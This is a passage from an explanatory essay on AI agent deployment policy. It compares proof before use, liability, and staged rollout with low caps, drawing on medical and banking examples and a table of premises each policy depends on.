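| 2. Nobody can foresee the change well enough | Needed, but only in the weaker form, or proof becomes impossible | Needed only in the weaker form | Not needed |
| 3. Harm can come before detection | Must be true even of a small trial | Must be true at full scale | Acceptable only if money can repair the harm |
| 4. Guardrails work at an acceptable cost | Must become true, or the wait never ends | Must already be true of the limits on the first stage | Not needed |
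| 5. Nobody has shown that guardrails are sufficient | Needed | Needed, as a reason to start small | Not needed |
| 6. Waiting prevents more harm than it causes | Must be true of all use | Must be true only of the wider use it postpones | Must be false |

**No use until proof** is the hardest position to defend, because its supporters have to show that even a small, closely checked trial would be too dangerous and that the proof they demand is possible. Both can be true of a system that protects a boiler or a power line, where one failure can kill and engineers can verify a simple protection system in advance. With a payment agent limited to £100 a payment, a small, closely checked trial would not be too dangerous, and the proof is not possible.

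**Ordinary use with liability** requires victims to know they were harmed and to be able to prove who caused it. The self-employed applicants whom the credit agent wrongly refused would probably never find out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that it is also becoming harder to trace who is accountable for an AI system's actions. If only one victim in ten can prove the cause, a company that pays only for proven harm will bear a tenth of the damage and have too little reason to prevent the rest.

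Liability can also fall on the wrong person. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the health law scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to sue a physician for trusting an AI system that had been right the last 20 times. Twenty correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 14%, so the physician's trust would be premature, but few doctors could work that out from their own patients. A large penalty is also not always enough to prevent a failure. Knight Capital failed even though it had a strong financial reason to prevent the loss, which it bore itself.

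**Staged deployment** depends least on the disputed premises. It assumes that tests will miss some changes, and it doesn't require proof that a guardrail will catch every fault. Wachter recommends something similar, telling Tradeoffs that medicine should start with low-stakes tools, such as software that writes up a doctor's notes, and learn from them before moving on. Akkil and colleagues would also test agents under realistic conditions before use, alongside the kinds of agents they will interact with.

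This policy needs a first stage in which the worst possible loss is acceptable. A bank can create one by setting a low cap, and a hospital can do so by hiding a model's output from its clinicians. If an agent's first real action could black out a city, the first stage would have to be a trial in which the agent does not control the equipment, and a clean record in that trial would not show what happens once the agent has control.
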